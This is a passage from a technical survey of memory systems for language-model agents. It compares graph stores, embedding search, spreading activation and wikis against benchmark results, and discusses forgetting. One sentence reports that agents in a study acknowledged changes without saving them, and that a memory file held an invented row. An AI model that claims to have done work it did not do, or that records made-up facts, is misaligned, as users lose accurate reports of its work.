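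When facts conflict, Zep gives priority to the one it received last, even though that fact may be out of date. For example, the agent might read an old wiki page on 4 May and write in its diary that Orsay runs the payment service. Under the published rules, the model could date that statement from 4 May and mark the correct link to Lyon as ended.

Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on LongMemEval, a set of questions about chat histories that average 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o answered 60.2% correctly with the whole history in its context window and 71.2% with about 1,600 tokens of facts and summaries from Zep. On questions about facts that had changed, like the handover to Lyon, GPT-4o's score rose from 78.2% to 83.3%. The smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 76.9% to 74.4% on these questions, so it may not have understood the dates well. Both models did worse with Zep on questions about what the assistant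 had said. GPT-4o fell from 94.6% to 80.4%, perhaps because the graph had left out details that were in the full text. The results show that a short selection can work better than an entire history, but not that a graph selects better than an ordinary search of the same messages.

### Notes that change their neighbours

In *A-MEM*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) object to preset kinds of entities and relations because an agent may learn something that doesn't fit them. Their system borrows from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping notes on cross-referenced cards. Each note keeps the original text and its date, and the model adds keywords, tags and a short description of the context. Software then finds the existing notes with the most similar embeddings, and the model chooses which of them to link to the new one. The links have no labels, so if the header note were linked to the Lyon note,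 the agent would have to read both to find out how they are related.

In a further step called memory evolution, the model may revise the keywords, tags and descriptions of neighbouring notes. When the Lyon note arrives, the model could change the description of the Orsay note from "who runs the payment service" to "who used to run the payment service". An agent that found only the Orsay note on 5 May would then have a reason to keep searching. But the revised note replaces the old one, so the previous description is lost even if the revision is wrong.

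Xu and colleagues measured the effect of each step on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long invented conversations. They scored answers by F1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. For questions that require facts from several sessions, GPT-4o mini scored as follows:

| Memory | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the context window | 18.4 |
| A-MEM without links or evolution | 24.6 |
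| A-MEM with links only | 31.2 |
| Full A-MEM | 45.9 |

Updating old notes helped more than linking them did. But on trick questions that the conversation doesn't answer, the full system scored 50.0, while the model scored 69.2 when given the whole conversation. Finding related notes seems to help when there is an answer, but it may also make the model more likely to answer when there isn't one.

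### Dated summaries and facts in one graph

A fact such as "Lyon team → runs → payment service" leaves out the event that made it true. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps event summaries and the facts extracted from them in the same graph. The model first writes "gists", short sentences that begin with a date, such as "[2 May] The Lyon team has taken over the payment service". It then extracts facts and can attach a start date, an end date or a single date to each. The graph connects each gist to the things named in facts from the same entry, and to other gists if their embeddings are similar enough.

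REMem keeps contradictory facts and doesn't close the old link when a new one arrives. The web shop's graph would record that Orsay ran the service from 10 March and Lyon from 2 May, and the agent would have to work out on 5 May that the second fact supersedes the first. A mistake here affects one answer and leaves the store intact, but the agent has to resolve the same conflict each time it comes up.

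Shu and colleagues report gains of 3.4 percentage points on recollection and 13.4 on reasoning. They tested recollection, or recalling events and their circumstances, on LoCoMo and on REALTALK, a collection of real conversations. They tested reasoning about order, duration and number on Complex-TR and Test of Time, two sets of questions about dated facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A language model judged the answers for the first three tests. HippoRAG 2 is another memory system that combines passages of text with a graph.

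| Method | LoCoMo | REALTALK | Complex-TR | Test of Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in context window | 76.7 | 65.1 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| Search by embeddings (NV-Embed-v2) | 73.0 | 59.5 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Mem0 | 49.7 | 14.3 | 41.0 | – |
| Graphiti | 52.5 | 35.3 | 78.8 | – |
| HippoRAG 2 | 74.0 | 55.8 | 81.5 | 66.9 |
| REMem, one search | 77.5 | 65.3 | 82.6 | 72.5 |
| REMem, repeated searches | 76.2 | 63.7 | 89.6 | 93.1 |

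The 13.4 points are the difference on Test of Time between REMem with repeated searches and the same language model reading the whole text, not another memory system. The paper does not identify the comparison behind the 3.4 points, but they match the difference in F1 on LoCoMo between REMem (42.4) and HippoRAG 2 (39.0). In the judged scores, REMem is about level with reading the whole text on both recollection tests and uses far fewer tokens per question.

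The large gain on Test of Time is also weak evidence that turning notes into a graph helps. The statements in that test are already tidy facts about anonymous entities, so the model had little to extract and REMem wrote no gists. When the model could search the same graph only once, it did worse than when it was given the whole text. Most of the gain therefore comes from letting the agent search several times and filter by date.

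Shu and colleagues also removed parts of the graph. On LoCoMo, the score fell from 76.2% to 74.1% without the facts and to 48.9% without the gists. On Complex-TR, it fell from 89.6% to 87.2% without the facts and to 80.9% without the gists. The gists are much like diary entries, so in this design the diary contributes most to the scores and the facts help somewhat.

### A diary and a graph side by side

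PENCIL is a small example of a system that keeps the two stores separate. De Marco, Galatolo and colleagues built it for conversational agents, including a humanoid robot called Abel (*Development of a Human-inspired Long-Term Memory for Interactive Conversational Agents*, 2025). During a conversation, a language model selects episodes to save and records what happened, where, when and with whom. Afterward, the model infers more general information about the person, such as their job, relationships and interests, and adds it to a graph with links to the supporting episodes.

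A new idea is provisional. It becomes permanent once enough episodes support it, and the system deletes it if too many conversations pass without further support. This is a sensible precaution against conclusions drawn from a misunderstanding, but the web shop's header rule, which only one episode supports, could easily expire before 5 May.

The evaluation used dialogues with 15 fictional people. The dataset has no official answers, so the team had GPT-4 write them. With GPT-4o, PENCIL scored 0.58 out of 1 for retrieving the expected keywords. It scored 0.65 on only the questions whose answers the model had saved, so poor choices about what to save explain only part of the errors.

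### Invented links and wrong merges

A language model can easily add links that the text doesn't support. *ActMem* (2026) calls one form of this "causal hallucination", in which the model treats facts that merely occur together as cause and effect. From the web shop's diary, for instance, the model might infer that the company gave the payment service to Lyon because of the failed release. ActMem filters such links by measuring how much the supposed cause helps predict the effect. This removes many far-fetched links, but two facts can predict each other without either causing the other.

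*KGCaRe* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about documents that prompts a model to derive new facts from those it has already extracted. In one worked example, a guardian needs consent from the parents, and the parents can delegate consent to a court. The model infers that the guardian can delegate consent to the court. The paper presents this invented link as a valid inference, but only the parents can delegate consent.

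Dates can go wrong in the same way. Shu and colleagues illustrate REMem with a passage about the footballer Lionel Messi, which mentions that two teammates "soon left for England" after the 2002–03 season. REMem dates both departures to June 2003, but Cesc Fàbregas joined Arsenal that September and Gerard Piqué joined Manchester United in 2004. The team cites REMem's dating of the departures as a strength. The same list of facts uses "2002-02" for February 2002 and "2002-03" for the season. A program that filters by date would probably read the second as March 2002.

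Merging fails when one name refers to two things, such as Apple the company and apple the fruit, an example used in *GAM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In the web shop, "checkout" is the page where customers pay, but it is also a common command in the version-control program Git. If both shared a node, a search for past checkout failures would return unrelated problems with source code. The opposite mistake is to create separate nodes for "payment service" and "payments backend" when both names refer to the same thing. The header rule might then be attached to one node and the Lyon team to the other, and an agent following links from the header would never reach the team.

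GAM tries to reduce such confusion by keeping the current conversation in a temporary graph. It adds the conversation to the long-term graph when a language model judges that the topic has changed, or when a full 2,048-token buffer forces a check. By then the model has more context for telling the two meanings apart. The long-term graph also keeps the original text with each summary, so a later reader can correct a bad summary.

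Agents that organise their own memory files make related mistakes. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), the most common error among agents given no guidance on structure was recording a relation on only one side. In the web shop, for example, the file on the Lyon team might list the payment service while the file on the payment service still lists Orsay. Agents also acknowledged changes in conversation without saving them, and one memory file contained an entirely invented row.

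### Lost conditions

Suppose the agent writes, "the Lyon team answers questions about the payment service, but only on weekends". The most obvious triple is "Lyon team → answers questions about → payment service". A triple holds only two things and the relation between them, so this one leaves out the weekend condition. An agent that reads it on a weekday will write to Lyon and get no reply.

Elliott, Levitt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overdose?*, added a fourth field for context. They extracted facts from 44 medical abstracts, had a language model turn the facts back into sentences, and compared these with the originals. The average similarity of the embeddings was 0.874 out of 1, higher than for facts without the fourth field. But it is easy to score well on this test, because removing a phrase like "only on weekends" from a sentence would probably change its embedding very little.

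*Wikontic* (2025) uses qualifiers, which are labelled details attached to a triple, such as a date or place. The Lyon fact could have the qualifier "when: weekends". KGCaRe runs a second extraction just for conditions, exceptions and alternatives. Zep has no special field for conditions in its published prompts, but the prompts call for a full sentence with all the relevant information, so "only on weekends" can be kept there even if the short label omits it. Keeping the original entry also preserves the condition, but the agent has to open the entry to see it.

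### Measured error rates

Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. At the low end, *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports problems in 2.4% of the 6,014 triples checked, which a research agent had extracted from its sources. In 1.48% of all the triples, the source didn't directly state the relation. Another 0.65% had no basis in the source, and 0.27% distorted the relation's direction or meaning. The check covered only extracted triples, so it could not reveal facts the model had missed.

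Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, found far more errors in memory systems for conversations. They generated long dialogues between assistants and 20 invented users, and marked what a system should remember and update. The dialogues deliberately include false statements by the assistant that the user never confirms. These are the results for the shorter of two versions of the test:

| System | Facts found (%) | Accuracy of extracted memories (%) | Updates made correctly (%) | Updates missed (%) |
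|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 74.0 |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 24.5 | 75.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 37.5 |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3 | 52.3 |

Zep has no extraction scores because its interface didn't let the team retrieve the memories from a given conversation. Its update score is the most relevant to the handover from Orsay to Lyon, and Zep missed more than half of the changes. Chen and colleagues attribute most missed updates to the earlier extraction step, since a system can't update a fact it never stored. Adding a graph to Mem0 made almost no difference. Some of the team work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS, so MemOS's lead deserves some caution.

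Models trained specifically to write memories can exceed these rates. *MemReader* (2026) describes small models of this kind. On the same test, the four-billion-parameter version found 96.6% of the facts and made 94.6% of the updates correctly. Such models may do worse on real conversations or an agent's technical notes than on generated dialogues.

Some failures are formatting errors rather than misreadings of the text. The model has to return facts in a format that a program can read, and one missing bracket can make the whole response unusable. *PersonalAI* (2025) reports average rates of unreadable output between 6.3% and 7.3% on three datasets. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B failed only 0.02% of the time, but the much larger DeepSeek V3 failed 31.2% of the time. *MemORAI* (2026) reports that more than 73% of A-MEM's outputs were malformed, though the paper presents a competing system and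 the figure may reflect the particular setup. A developer could easily overlook such failures if the program discards bad output without a warning.

### The cost in model calls

If each of Zep's published prompts is a separate model call, the short entry of 2 May requires at least eight calls. The model has to list the entities, check the list, match each of the two entities with existing nodes, extract the fact, look for duplicates, work out the dates, and look for contradictions. REMem uses two prompts, one for gists and one for facts. A-MEM's released code also makes two calls per note, according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), because one call handles both the links and the revisions to neighbouring notes.

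The difference matters when there are thousands of entries. Shu and colleagues found Graphiti about a hundred times less efficient at building its graph than Mem0 or REMem, and suspect that its many rounds of calls are the cause. REMem took about an hour to process LoCoMo's ten conversations, which contain 5,882 messages. At GPT-4.1 mini prices, building the graphs cost roughly $1.50. Building them and answering all 1,986 questions cost $2.53 with one search per question and $10.02 with repeated searches, compared with $0.75 for ordinary embedding search.

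## How an agent searches the graph, and when that beats plain search

Building a graph takes several model calls per note, so it is worthwhile only if it helps the agent enough at search time. Leaving the notes as text and searching them by embedding takes less compute.

### Search by embedding

When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding and ranks the stored notes by cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, this is a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. The harness then puts the top few notes into the context window. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

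The method's weakness is that it compares each note with the question separately. Suppose that on 5 May the web-shop agent searches for "checkout release failed, whom should I ask?" The entry about the version header ranks high because it describes a failed checkout release. The entry about the Lyon team mentions neither checkout nor a release, and it matters only because the team runs the payment service named in the header entry. A search over three entries can return them all, but in a diary of thousands, notes on other failed releases would probably push the Lyon entry out of the results.

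*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a collection of Wikipedia passages. The question is which county soccer player Erik Hort was born in. A strong embedding model ranks Hort's own article first, which says he was born in Montebello, New York. It ranks the articles on Horton Park, a small arboretum in Minnesota, and Hertfordshire, an English county, next. Both superficially resemble the question, but the agent needs the article on Montebello, which names Rockland County.

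An agent can get around this by reading the header entry, noticing the payment service, and searching again for whoever runs it. Each extra search takes time and another model call, and the agent has to realise that something is missing. Graph search is meant to reach the second note in a single search.

### Following links with personalised PageRank

Personalised PageRank is a variant of the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. Imagine a walker who starts at the node that the question mentions. At every step the walker either jumps back to the start or follows a random link from the current node. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

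p = αs + (1 − α)Wᵀp

- p is the list of scores, one for each node.
- s is the list of starting weights, which add up to 1. If the search starts from one node, that node has 1 and the others have 0.
- α is the probability of jumping back to the start at each step. A higher α keeps the search closer to home.
- W is a table with a row and a column for each node. If a node has k links, its row has 1/k in the column of each neighbour and 0 elsewhere.
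- Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying it by p adds up what each node receives from its neighbours.

Take a small version of the web shop's graph, with links in both directions between checkout and payment, payment and the Lyon team, and payment and the header rule. The search starts from checkout, with α = 0.5. Payment has three links, so it passes a third of its score along each, and the formula becomes:

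- checkout = 0.5 + 0.5 × payment/3
- payment = 0.5 × (checkout + Lyon team + header rule)
- Lyon team = header rule = 0.5 × payment/3

Substituting the first and third lines into the second gives payment = 0.25 + payment/4, so payment scores 1/3.

| Node | Score |
|---|---|
| Checkout | 0.56 |
| Payment | 0.33 |
| Lyon team | 0.06 |
| Header rule | 0.06 |
| An unconnected note | 0 |

The Lyon team now has a score even though it doesn't resemble the question. An unconnected note about another failed release gets no score, even if its wording is very similar to the question's.

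The scores depend only on the links, which causes two problems. The first is that the algorithm ignores dates, so unless the software first removes links that have ended, the old link to the Orsay team stays in the graph and Orsay and Lyon each score 0.04. The second problem is hubs, which are nodes with many links. If payment had 100 links instead of three, the Lyon team and 98 other things would each score less than 0.002.

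### HippoRAG 2

HippoRAG 2 combines this algorithm with embedding search. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues present it as "non-parametric continual learning", meaning that the system takes in new knowledge without changing the model's weights. A language model first extracts triples from every passage. The software links phrases with very similar embeddings, such as "payment service" and "payments backend". It also makes each passage a node and connects that node to every phrase extracted from the passage.

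To answer a question, the system compares the question's embedding with those of the triples and takes the five closest matches. A language model then discards the triples that don't help. Up to five phrases from the remaining triples become starting points for personalised PageRank. All the passages are starting points too, but the system multiplies their weights by 0.05. It then ranks the passages by their final scores and gives the best ones to the model that writes the answer. If the language model discards every triple, the system uses ordinary embedding search instead.

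For the question about Hort, the filter keeps the triples that give Montebello and New York as his birthplace. The search then ranks the Montebello article third, ahead of Hertfordshire.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared this with embedding search using NV-Embed-v2, the strongest embedding model they tried. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the answers, which they scored by F1.

| Test | Evidence needed | Embedding search | Original HippoRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
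|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | Usually one passage | 61.9 | 55.3 | 63.3 |
| PopQA | Usually one passage | 55.7 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| MuSiQue | Several passages | 45.7 | 35.1 | 48.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Several passages | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA | Several passages | 75.3 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| LV-Eval | Several passages | 9.8 | 8.4 | 12.9 |
| NarrativeQA | Much of a novel | 25.7 | 16.3 | 25.9 |

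The paper reports a headline gain of 7 points on questions that need several passages. This matches the increase in the share of needed passages found in the first five search results. Answers improved by about 4 points on average across the four tests of this kind, but more than half of that gain came from 2WikiMultihopQA, and the gain on HotpotQA was negligible. Still, the new version is no worse than embedding search on any of the seven tests, whereas the original was worse on five.

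The team also changed parts of the system and measured how many of the needed passages it found on MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA:

| Version | Needed passages found in the top five (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.1 |
| No filter | 86.4 |
| No passage nodes | 81.0 |
| Starts from names found in the question | 74.6 |
| Starts from nodes that resemble the whole question | 59.6 |

Embedding search alone found 80.2% on average, so the graph barely improves on it without the passage nodes. Using the graph is worse than not using it if the search starts from the wrong place. The filter makes little difference on average, perhaps because it removes useful triples along with useless ones.

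An analysis of 100 failures supports this. Before filtering, 7 of them had no phrase from the right passages, and after filtering, 26 did. In 50, at least half the starting phrases were right, but the graph search still failed. Missing information in the graph was seldom the problem, since only 2 failures had no relevant phrase directly linked to the starting points.

"Continual learning" is too strong a term for what HippoRAG 2 does. The main tests use fixed collections of text and measure whether the system can find and combine facts in them. It can add a new passage without damaging the old ones, but so can a system that just saves text files in a folder. It also has no rule for deciding that a newer fact (Lyon) has replaced an older one (Orsay).

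### Spreading activation in SYNAPSE

*SYNAPSE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Collins and Loftus's theory of spreading activation to search conversations. Each turn becomes a node with a date, and every five turns a language model extracts concepts, which also become nodes. Links connect each turn to the next and to the concepts it mentions, and connect related concepts to each other.

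A search starts from the notes that match the question best by embedding or by keyword. Their initial activation is proportional to their similarity to the question. The software then updates every node three times, according to this formula:

uᵢ = (1 − δ)aᵢ + Σⱼ S · wⱼᵢ · aⱼ / fan(j)

Here aᵢ is the current activation of node i, and uᵢ is its new activation before any competition. Each node keeps 1 − δ of its current activation, with δ = 0.5. It also receives activation from each neighbour j, scaled by S = 0.8 and by the strength of the link, wⱼᵢ. This amount is divided by fan(j), the number of links leading out of j, so a hub passes little activation to each neighbour. With links of full strength, a payment node at 0.8 would pass 0.21 to each neighbour if it had three, but only 0.006 if it had 100.

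The strongest nodes then suppress weaker ones, a step called lateral inhibition. For each stronger node among the top seven, a node's value drops by an amount proportional to the gap between them. If the constant of proportionality is 0.1, a node at 0.21 with one stronger node at 0.80 drops to 0.15. A final function maps each result to a value between 0 and 1.

The final ranking weights similarity to the question at 0.5, activation at 0.3, and ordinary PageRank at 0.2. Ordinary PageRank favours well-connected nodes whatever the question is. If even the top node's activation is below 0.12, the system replies that it has no record of the matter.

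On LoCoMo, with GPT-4o mini, SYNAPSE had an average F1 of 40.5, compared with 39.7 for Zep and 33.3 for A-MEM. These averages exclude adversarial questions, which are about things the conversation never mentions. The 7.2-point gain reported in the paper's summary is over A-MEM, while the lead over Zep is 0.8 points. Jiang and colleagues reran A-MEM with the same model but apparently took Zep's result from its default set-up, so such a small lead is weak evidence that SYNAPSE is better than Zep.

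They then switched off parts of the system:

| Version | Average F1 without adversarial questions | F1 on adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full SYNAPSE | 40.5 | 96.6 |
| No rejection of weak matches | 40.3 | 67.2 |
| No lateral inhibition | 39.4 | 71.5 |
| No graph structure | 32.9 | 88.2 |
| No spreading activation | 30.5 | 70.4 |
| Embeddings only | 25.2 | 69.2 |

Spreading activation appears to matter a great deal, and inhibition much less. But removing activation alone did more harm than removing the graph, which is odd because activation needs a graph to spread over. The baseline in the last row is also weak, because SYNAPSE uses a small embedding model that produces lists of 384 numbers, while HippoRAG 2 was compared against a model with seven billion weights.

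Removing the division by fan(j) lowered the score on open-domain questions, which call for outside knowledge or reasoning from context, from 25.9 to 16.8. This is good evidence that hubs are a real problem. Setting δ to 0, so that nodes keep all their activation between updates, cut the score on questions about time from 50.1 to 14.2. δ makes activation fade between the three updates of a single search, and another parameter weakens links between turns that are far apart in time. Neither depends on how old a note is today, so the equations don't support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that decay lets the system tell current facts from obsolete ones. One worked example lowers an old fact's score because of its age, but the published scoring formula has no term for this.

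The system uses about 814 tokens per question instead of 16,910 for the whole conversation, and costs $0.24 per thousand questions instead of $2.67, not counting the cost of building the graph. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is hardly worth maintaining for a short history. The web shop's three entries are an example. The researchers also found that inhibition can hurt performance on simple questions, where retrieving everything works better.

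Paul, Sharma and Sareen (2026) describe a more extreme form of the hub problem in *GAAMA*. In an early version of their system, each person in a conversation had a node with 400 to 500 links or more. Reducing the influence of these nodes helped only slightly. The researchers replaced them with nodes for topics, such as "camping trip", which typically left about a thirtieth as many links. For the web shop, this would mean connecting notes through "payment service headers" instead of through a payment node that half the diary mentions.

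### Wikis as graphs

A wiki is also a graph, with pages as nodes and hyperlinks as untyped links. The web shop's page on the payment service could say that Lyon has run it since 2 May and link to a page on the Lyon team. From the link alone, a program can determine that the two pages are connected, but not whether Lyon runs the service, uses it, or complained about it. An agent can determine this by reading the sentence around the link. That sentence can also include a condition such as "only on weekends", which a triple would lose. The agent chooses which links to open without using a scoring formula.

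Anthropic tested such wikis in November 2026, and 机器之心 reports the results. The first test used about 350,000 internal files (some 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company Anthropic bought in May. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 explored the files, wrote linked pages, merged duplicates, and checked claims against the originals. Other agents then answered 25 questions about the files, and the team counted how many marking criteria their answers met.

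| Test | Search alone (%) | Wiki alone (%) | Wiki and search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company files, 25 questions | 53 | 48 | 61 |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone did worse than search, though it had improved a lot from 13% after two sessions. It worked best as a map for an agent that could also search, and this combination used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone. The test had only 25 questions, so a few of them could account for the eight-point difference.

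A second test had 24 questions about company mergers, and more than half required information from several documents. Agents that consulted a wiki scored 87%, compared with 73% for agents with only search. In another legal task, the agent could often find what it needed in a single file, and the wiki gave no clear advantage. This fits the results for HippoRAG 2, where the graph helped most when the evidence was scattered.

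In one task, agents turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki of 68 pages totalling 203 kilobytes, so an agent might as well read the originals. In a different task, the wiki initially left out important contract terms, and Anthropic improved it by having Claude rewrite the instructions for building it.

None of these comparisons holds total compute equal. 박정환 (2026) notes in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* that creating and maintaining the wiki also takes compute. Reading all 420 million tokens once would use up the savings from 21,000 questions. The agents may have read much less, but a wiki of this size still makes sense only for files that people ask about often.

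### What recall tests measure

Most claims about agent memory rest on two tests of conversational recall. LoCoMo's ten conversations each run to as many as 35 sessions. Paul and colleagues count these questions, leaving out the adversarial ones:

| Type | Questions |
|---|---|
| Answer in one part of the conversation | 841 |
| Answer spread over several sessions | 282 |
| When something happened, or in what order | 321 |
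| Requires outside knowledge or reasoning from context | 96 |

More than half of the questions can be answered from one place in the conversation, which suits embedding search. The conversations average about 16,000 tokens, so a current model can easily read a whole conversation. LongMemEval's chat histories are about seven times as long but still fit in many current context windows. Some LongMemEval questions are about things the user never mentioned.

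Scores depend on the marking method. If the correct answer is "Lyon team", the answer "Orsay team" gets an F1 of 0.5, because one of its two words matches. Many teams therefore use a language model as a judge, but judges also mark differently. Paul and colleagues' judge gives credit for every key fact in the answer and doesn't deduct for extra claims, so "Either Orsay or Lyon" would get full marks.

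Published scores for the same system therefore vary a lot. In 2025 the developers of Mem0 and Zep argued publicly over Zep's score on LoCoMo. Mem0's paper reported 66%, and Zep's developers countered with 84%. Mem0's developers objected that the 84% counted correct answers to adversarial questions but left those questions out of the total, and they calculated 58%. Zep's developers then revised their figure to 75%.

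The names of the question types are also in doubt. Xu and colleagues report scores for A-MEM, and for giving the model the whole conversation, on questions that span several sessions. Jiang and colleagues' comparison lists the same scores under questions about time. One of the papers has presumably mislabelled them, so a system described as good at connecting sessions may instead be good at answering questions about time.

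A deeper problem with recall tests is that an agent rarely needs to answer questions about its past. A recall test might ask which header the payment service needs, but on 5 May the web-shop agent is only told to release the checkout and has to remember the header without being asked. Zhang (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, built 100 scenarios of this kind, in which the agent has to apply a remembered rule or pattern that the request doesn't mention. No design was best at everything. LangMem, which stores separate facts, was best at applying rules. Zhang's own BRIDGE, which stores summaries of whole blocks of conversation, was best at continuing a pattern from examples, because splitting the examples into facts had destroyed their form. BRIDGE often retrieved the right rule, but the model then ignored it. Displaying the rule more prominently largely solved this problem, which a recall test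 would not have revealed.

### Graphs against plain files

Zhang also argues against elaborate memory on the recall tests themselves. BRIDGE has no graph and combines embedding search with BM25, a standard keyword method that gives more weight to rare words. It then puts the notes it finds in chronological order. It needs one model call to store something and one to answer a question. On LongMemEval and another test, BEAM, its scores were statistically indistinguishable from the best previous results. On a third, EverMemBench, it beat the best competing memory by about 6 points when both used the same model to write the answers.

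Kumar (2026), writing for the company Hatchery in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reports that an agent searching its own event logs matches or beats specialised systems on all the major memory tests, and that it improves as models do. He argues that a system that extracts facts when it records an event has to guess what will matter later, whereas an agent that searches the full log when it needs something already knows what it is looking for.

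Commercial practice tends to be similar. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Applied AI team started with markdown files that the harness loaded at the start of a session. The team later moved to a file system with version histories, permissions, and controls on simultaneous edits. An agent can search such files with grep, a command that finds exact strings of text. Grep is often better than embedding search for finding an error code or a header name.

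Nearly everyone in this debate is testing a system of their own, and fully independent comparisons at equal cost are hard to find. The fairest evidence comes from comparisons in which the testers built neither side:

| Testers | Test | Plain embedding search | Someone else's graph system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues | Average F1 over seven tests | 57.0 | GraphRAG: 49.6 |
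| Paul and colleagues | LoCoMo, model as judge | 75.0 | Original HippoRAG: 69.9 |
| Shu and colleagues | LoCoMo, model as judge | 73.0 | Graphiti: 52.5 |

Plain search won all three, and it was also cheaper to set up. The testers may have run the other systems with poor settings, but they had no obvious reason to favour plain search, which their own systems also had to beat. (Jiang and colleagues left HippoRAG out of their LoCoMo comparison as unsuited to ongoing conversations, although two of these teams ran a version of it there.)

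The averages combine results that differ by question type. In the test by Paul and colleagues, plain search beat the original HippoRAG by 87.1 to 74.1 on questions with the answer in one place. HippoRAG led by 67.0 to 59.0 on questions about time, and by 67.7 to 44.6 on those requiring outside knowledge or context. It lost by 61.7 to 67.5 on questions that span several sessions, where a graph ought to be most useful, and hubs are a likely cause.

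The newer graph systems beat plain search, but following links accounts for only part of their lead. GAAMA scored 78.9% on the same test, 3.9 points more than plain search. Paul and colleagues found that adding personalised PageRank to embedding search over the same nodes raised the score by 1.0 point. Their formula gives PageRank a weight of 0.1, against 1.0 for similarity. The rest of GAAMA's lead presumably comes from the facts and general conclusions that a language model had extracted from the conversations. Similarly, most of REMem's large gain on dated facts came from letting the agent search repeatedly.

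A graph is therefore most likely to beat plain search when an answer is spread over several notes, the notes share specific names, and the agent doesn't have time to search again. For a capable agent with time for three or four searches, the links save some effort but seldom lead to notes it couldn't have found by itself. The web-shop agent, for example, could find the Lyon team with two searches of a text file.

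A graph's dates may be a better reason to keep it than its links. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Turowski (2026) gave models four retrieved statements, including the current version of a fact. Qwen2.5-7B always answered correctly when the other three were unrelated, but its accuracy fell to 44.6% when one of them was an outdated version of the same fact. Retrieving more text lowered accuracy further, from 45% with 64 tokens of search results to 32% with 512 tokens, even though the results always included the newest statement.

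Plain search is likely to return the Orsay and Lyon entries together because they are similar. If the graph records that the Orsay link ended on 2 May, the harness can remove the Orsay entry before the model reads anything. The benefit probably shrinks as models improve, since the larger and newer Qwen3-14B still got 87.8% right when it was shown the outdated statement.

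## How stored memories are lost or go stale, and how offline review repairs them

Keeping lessons in text instead of in the weights protects them from retraining, but it doesn't guarantee the agent will benefit from them later. New entries can crowd out a useful old one, a summary can omit the detail that mattered, a rewrite can delete an earlier lesson, and an entry that was once true can mislead the agent after the facts change. Each problem needs a different repair, so a developer has to find out which one occurred.

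### Four checks on a stored lesson

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* divides the path from a stored lesson to better work into four checks. The web-shop agent could fail any of them on 5 May:

| Check | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Is the lesson still in the store? | A cleanup deleted the header entry because the agent hadn't opened it since March |
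| Access | Does it reach the context window? | The search returns five notes on other failed releases |
| Utilization | Does the agent take it into account? | The agent reads the Lyon entry but writes to the team named in an old manual |
| Effect | Does it improve the result? | The agent adds the header, but the payment service now requires a newer version of it |

Functional forgetting occurs when a model fails to access or use a stored note. Access depends partly on the model's tendency to check its notes. 机器之心 reports that in Anthropic's database experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 read its notes before answering about nine times out of ten without a reminder, while the older Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time. A model can also understand a note but fail to use it, as when some models identify that a fact has changed and still answer based on the old one.

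The paper's hypothesis is that the least reliable check limits the whole chain. Suppose 95% of lessons survive in the store, the search finds 40% of those, the agent uses 90% of what it finds, and 80% of what it uses helps. Then about 27% of the lessons help. Perfect preservation would raise this only to 29%, while doubling the search rate would raise it to 55%. Better preservation could also lower the total, because more notes would compete in each search.

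To measure how long a lesson lasts, the paper compares an agent with its memory to an identical agent without it, once right after learning and again later. If the diary first raises the success rate on releases from 50% to 80%, the gain is 30 points. If the rates are 50% and 65% two months and 500 notes later, the gain is 15 points, so the agent has retained half of the original 30. A developer needs the first measurement to tell whether the agent forgot the lesson or never learned it.

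### Crowded stores and worn-out summaries

Functional forgetting can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the harness loads the five notes most similar to the task, and each new note has a 2% chance of matching "checkout release failed" better than the header entry does. After 300 new notes, about six will rank above the header entry, and the agent will no longer see it. The entry is intact, and a search for "version header" would still find it, but on 5 May the agent doesn't yet know to search for that.

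Summarizing shrinks the store but can lose details that no search can recover. The model might rewrite "calls to the payment service need a version header since the March update, confirmed in the test environment" as "payment service calls need a header", and later as "check headers before releases". Each version is a fair summary of the one before it, but the last one leaves out which service and header are involved and how the agent knew. Time and scope are easy to lose, and without them the agent can't tell whether a note still applies.

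According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, repeated rewriting by a language model made memory more useful at first and then less useful, and systems that kept the raw episodes could remain competitive. The paper recommends keeping links from each summary to the episodes behind it. If an episode turns out to be wrong, a program can then find the summaries that depend on it, which would stay wrong if only the episode were corrected.

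### Backward transfer

Researchers measure the effect of later learning on earlier abilities as backward transfer. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, use this formula for an agent that goes through T stages, each with its own group of tasks:

BWT = Σ nᵢ · (P(T, i) − P(i, i)) / Σ nᵢ, summed over i = 1 to T − 1

- P(i, i) is the success rate on group i at the stage that introduced it.
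- P(T, i) is the success rate on the same tasks after the last stage.
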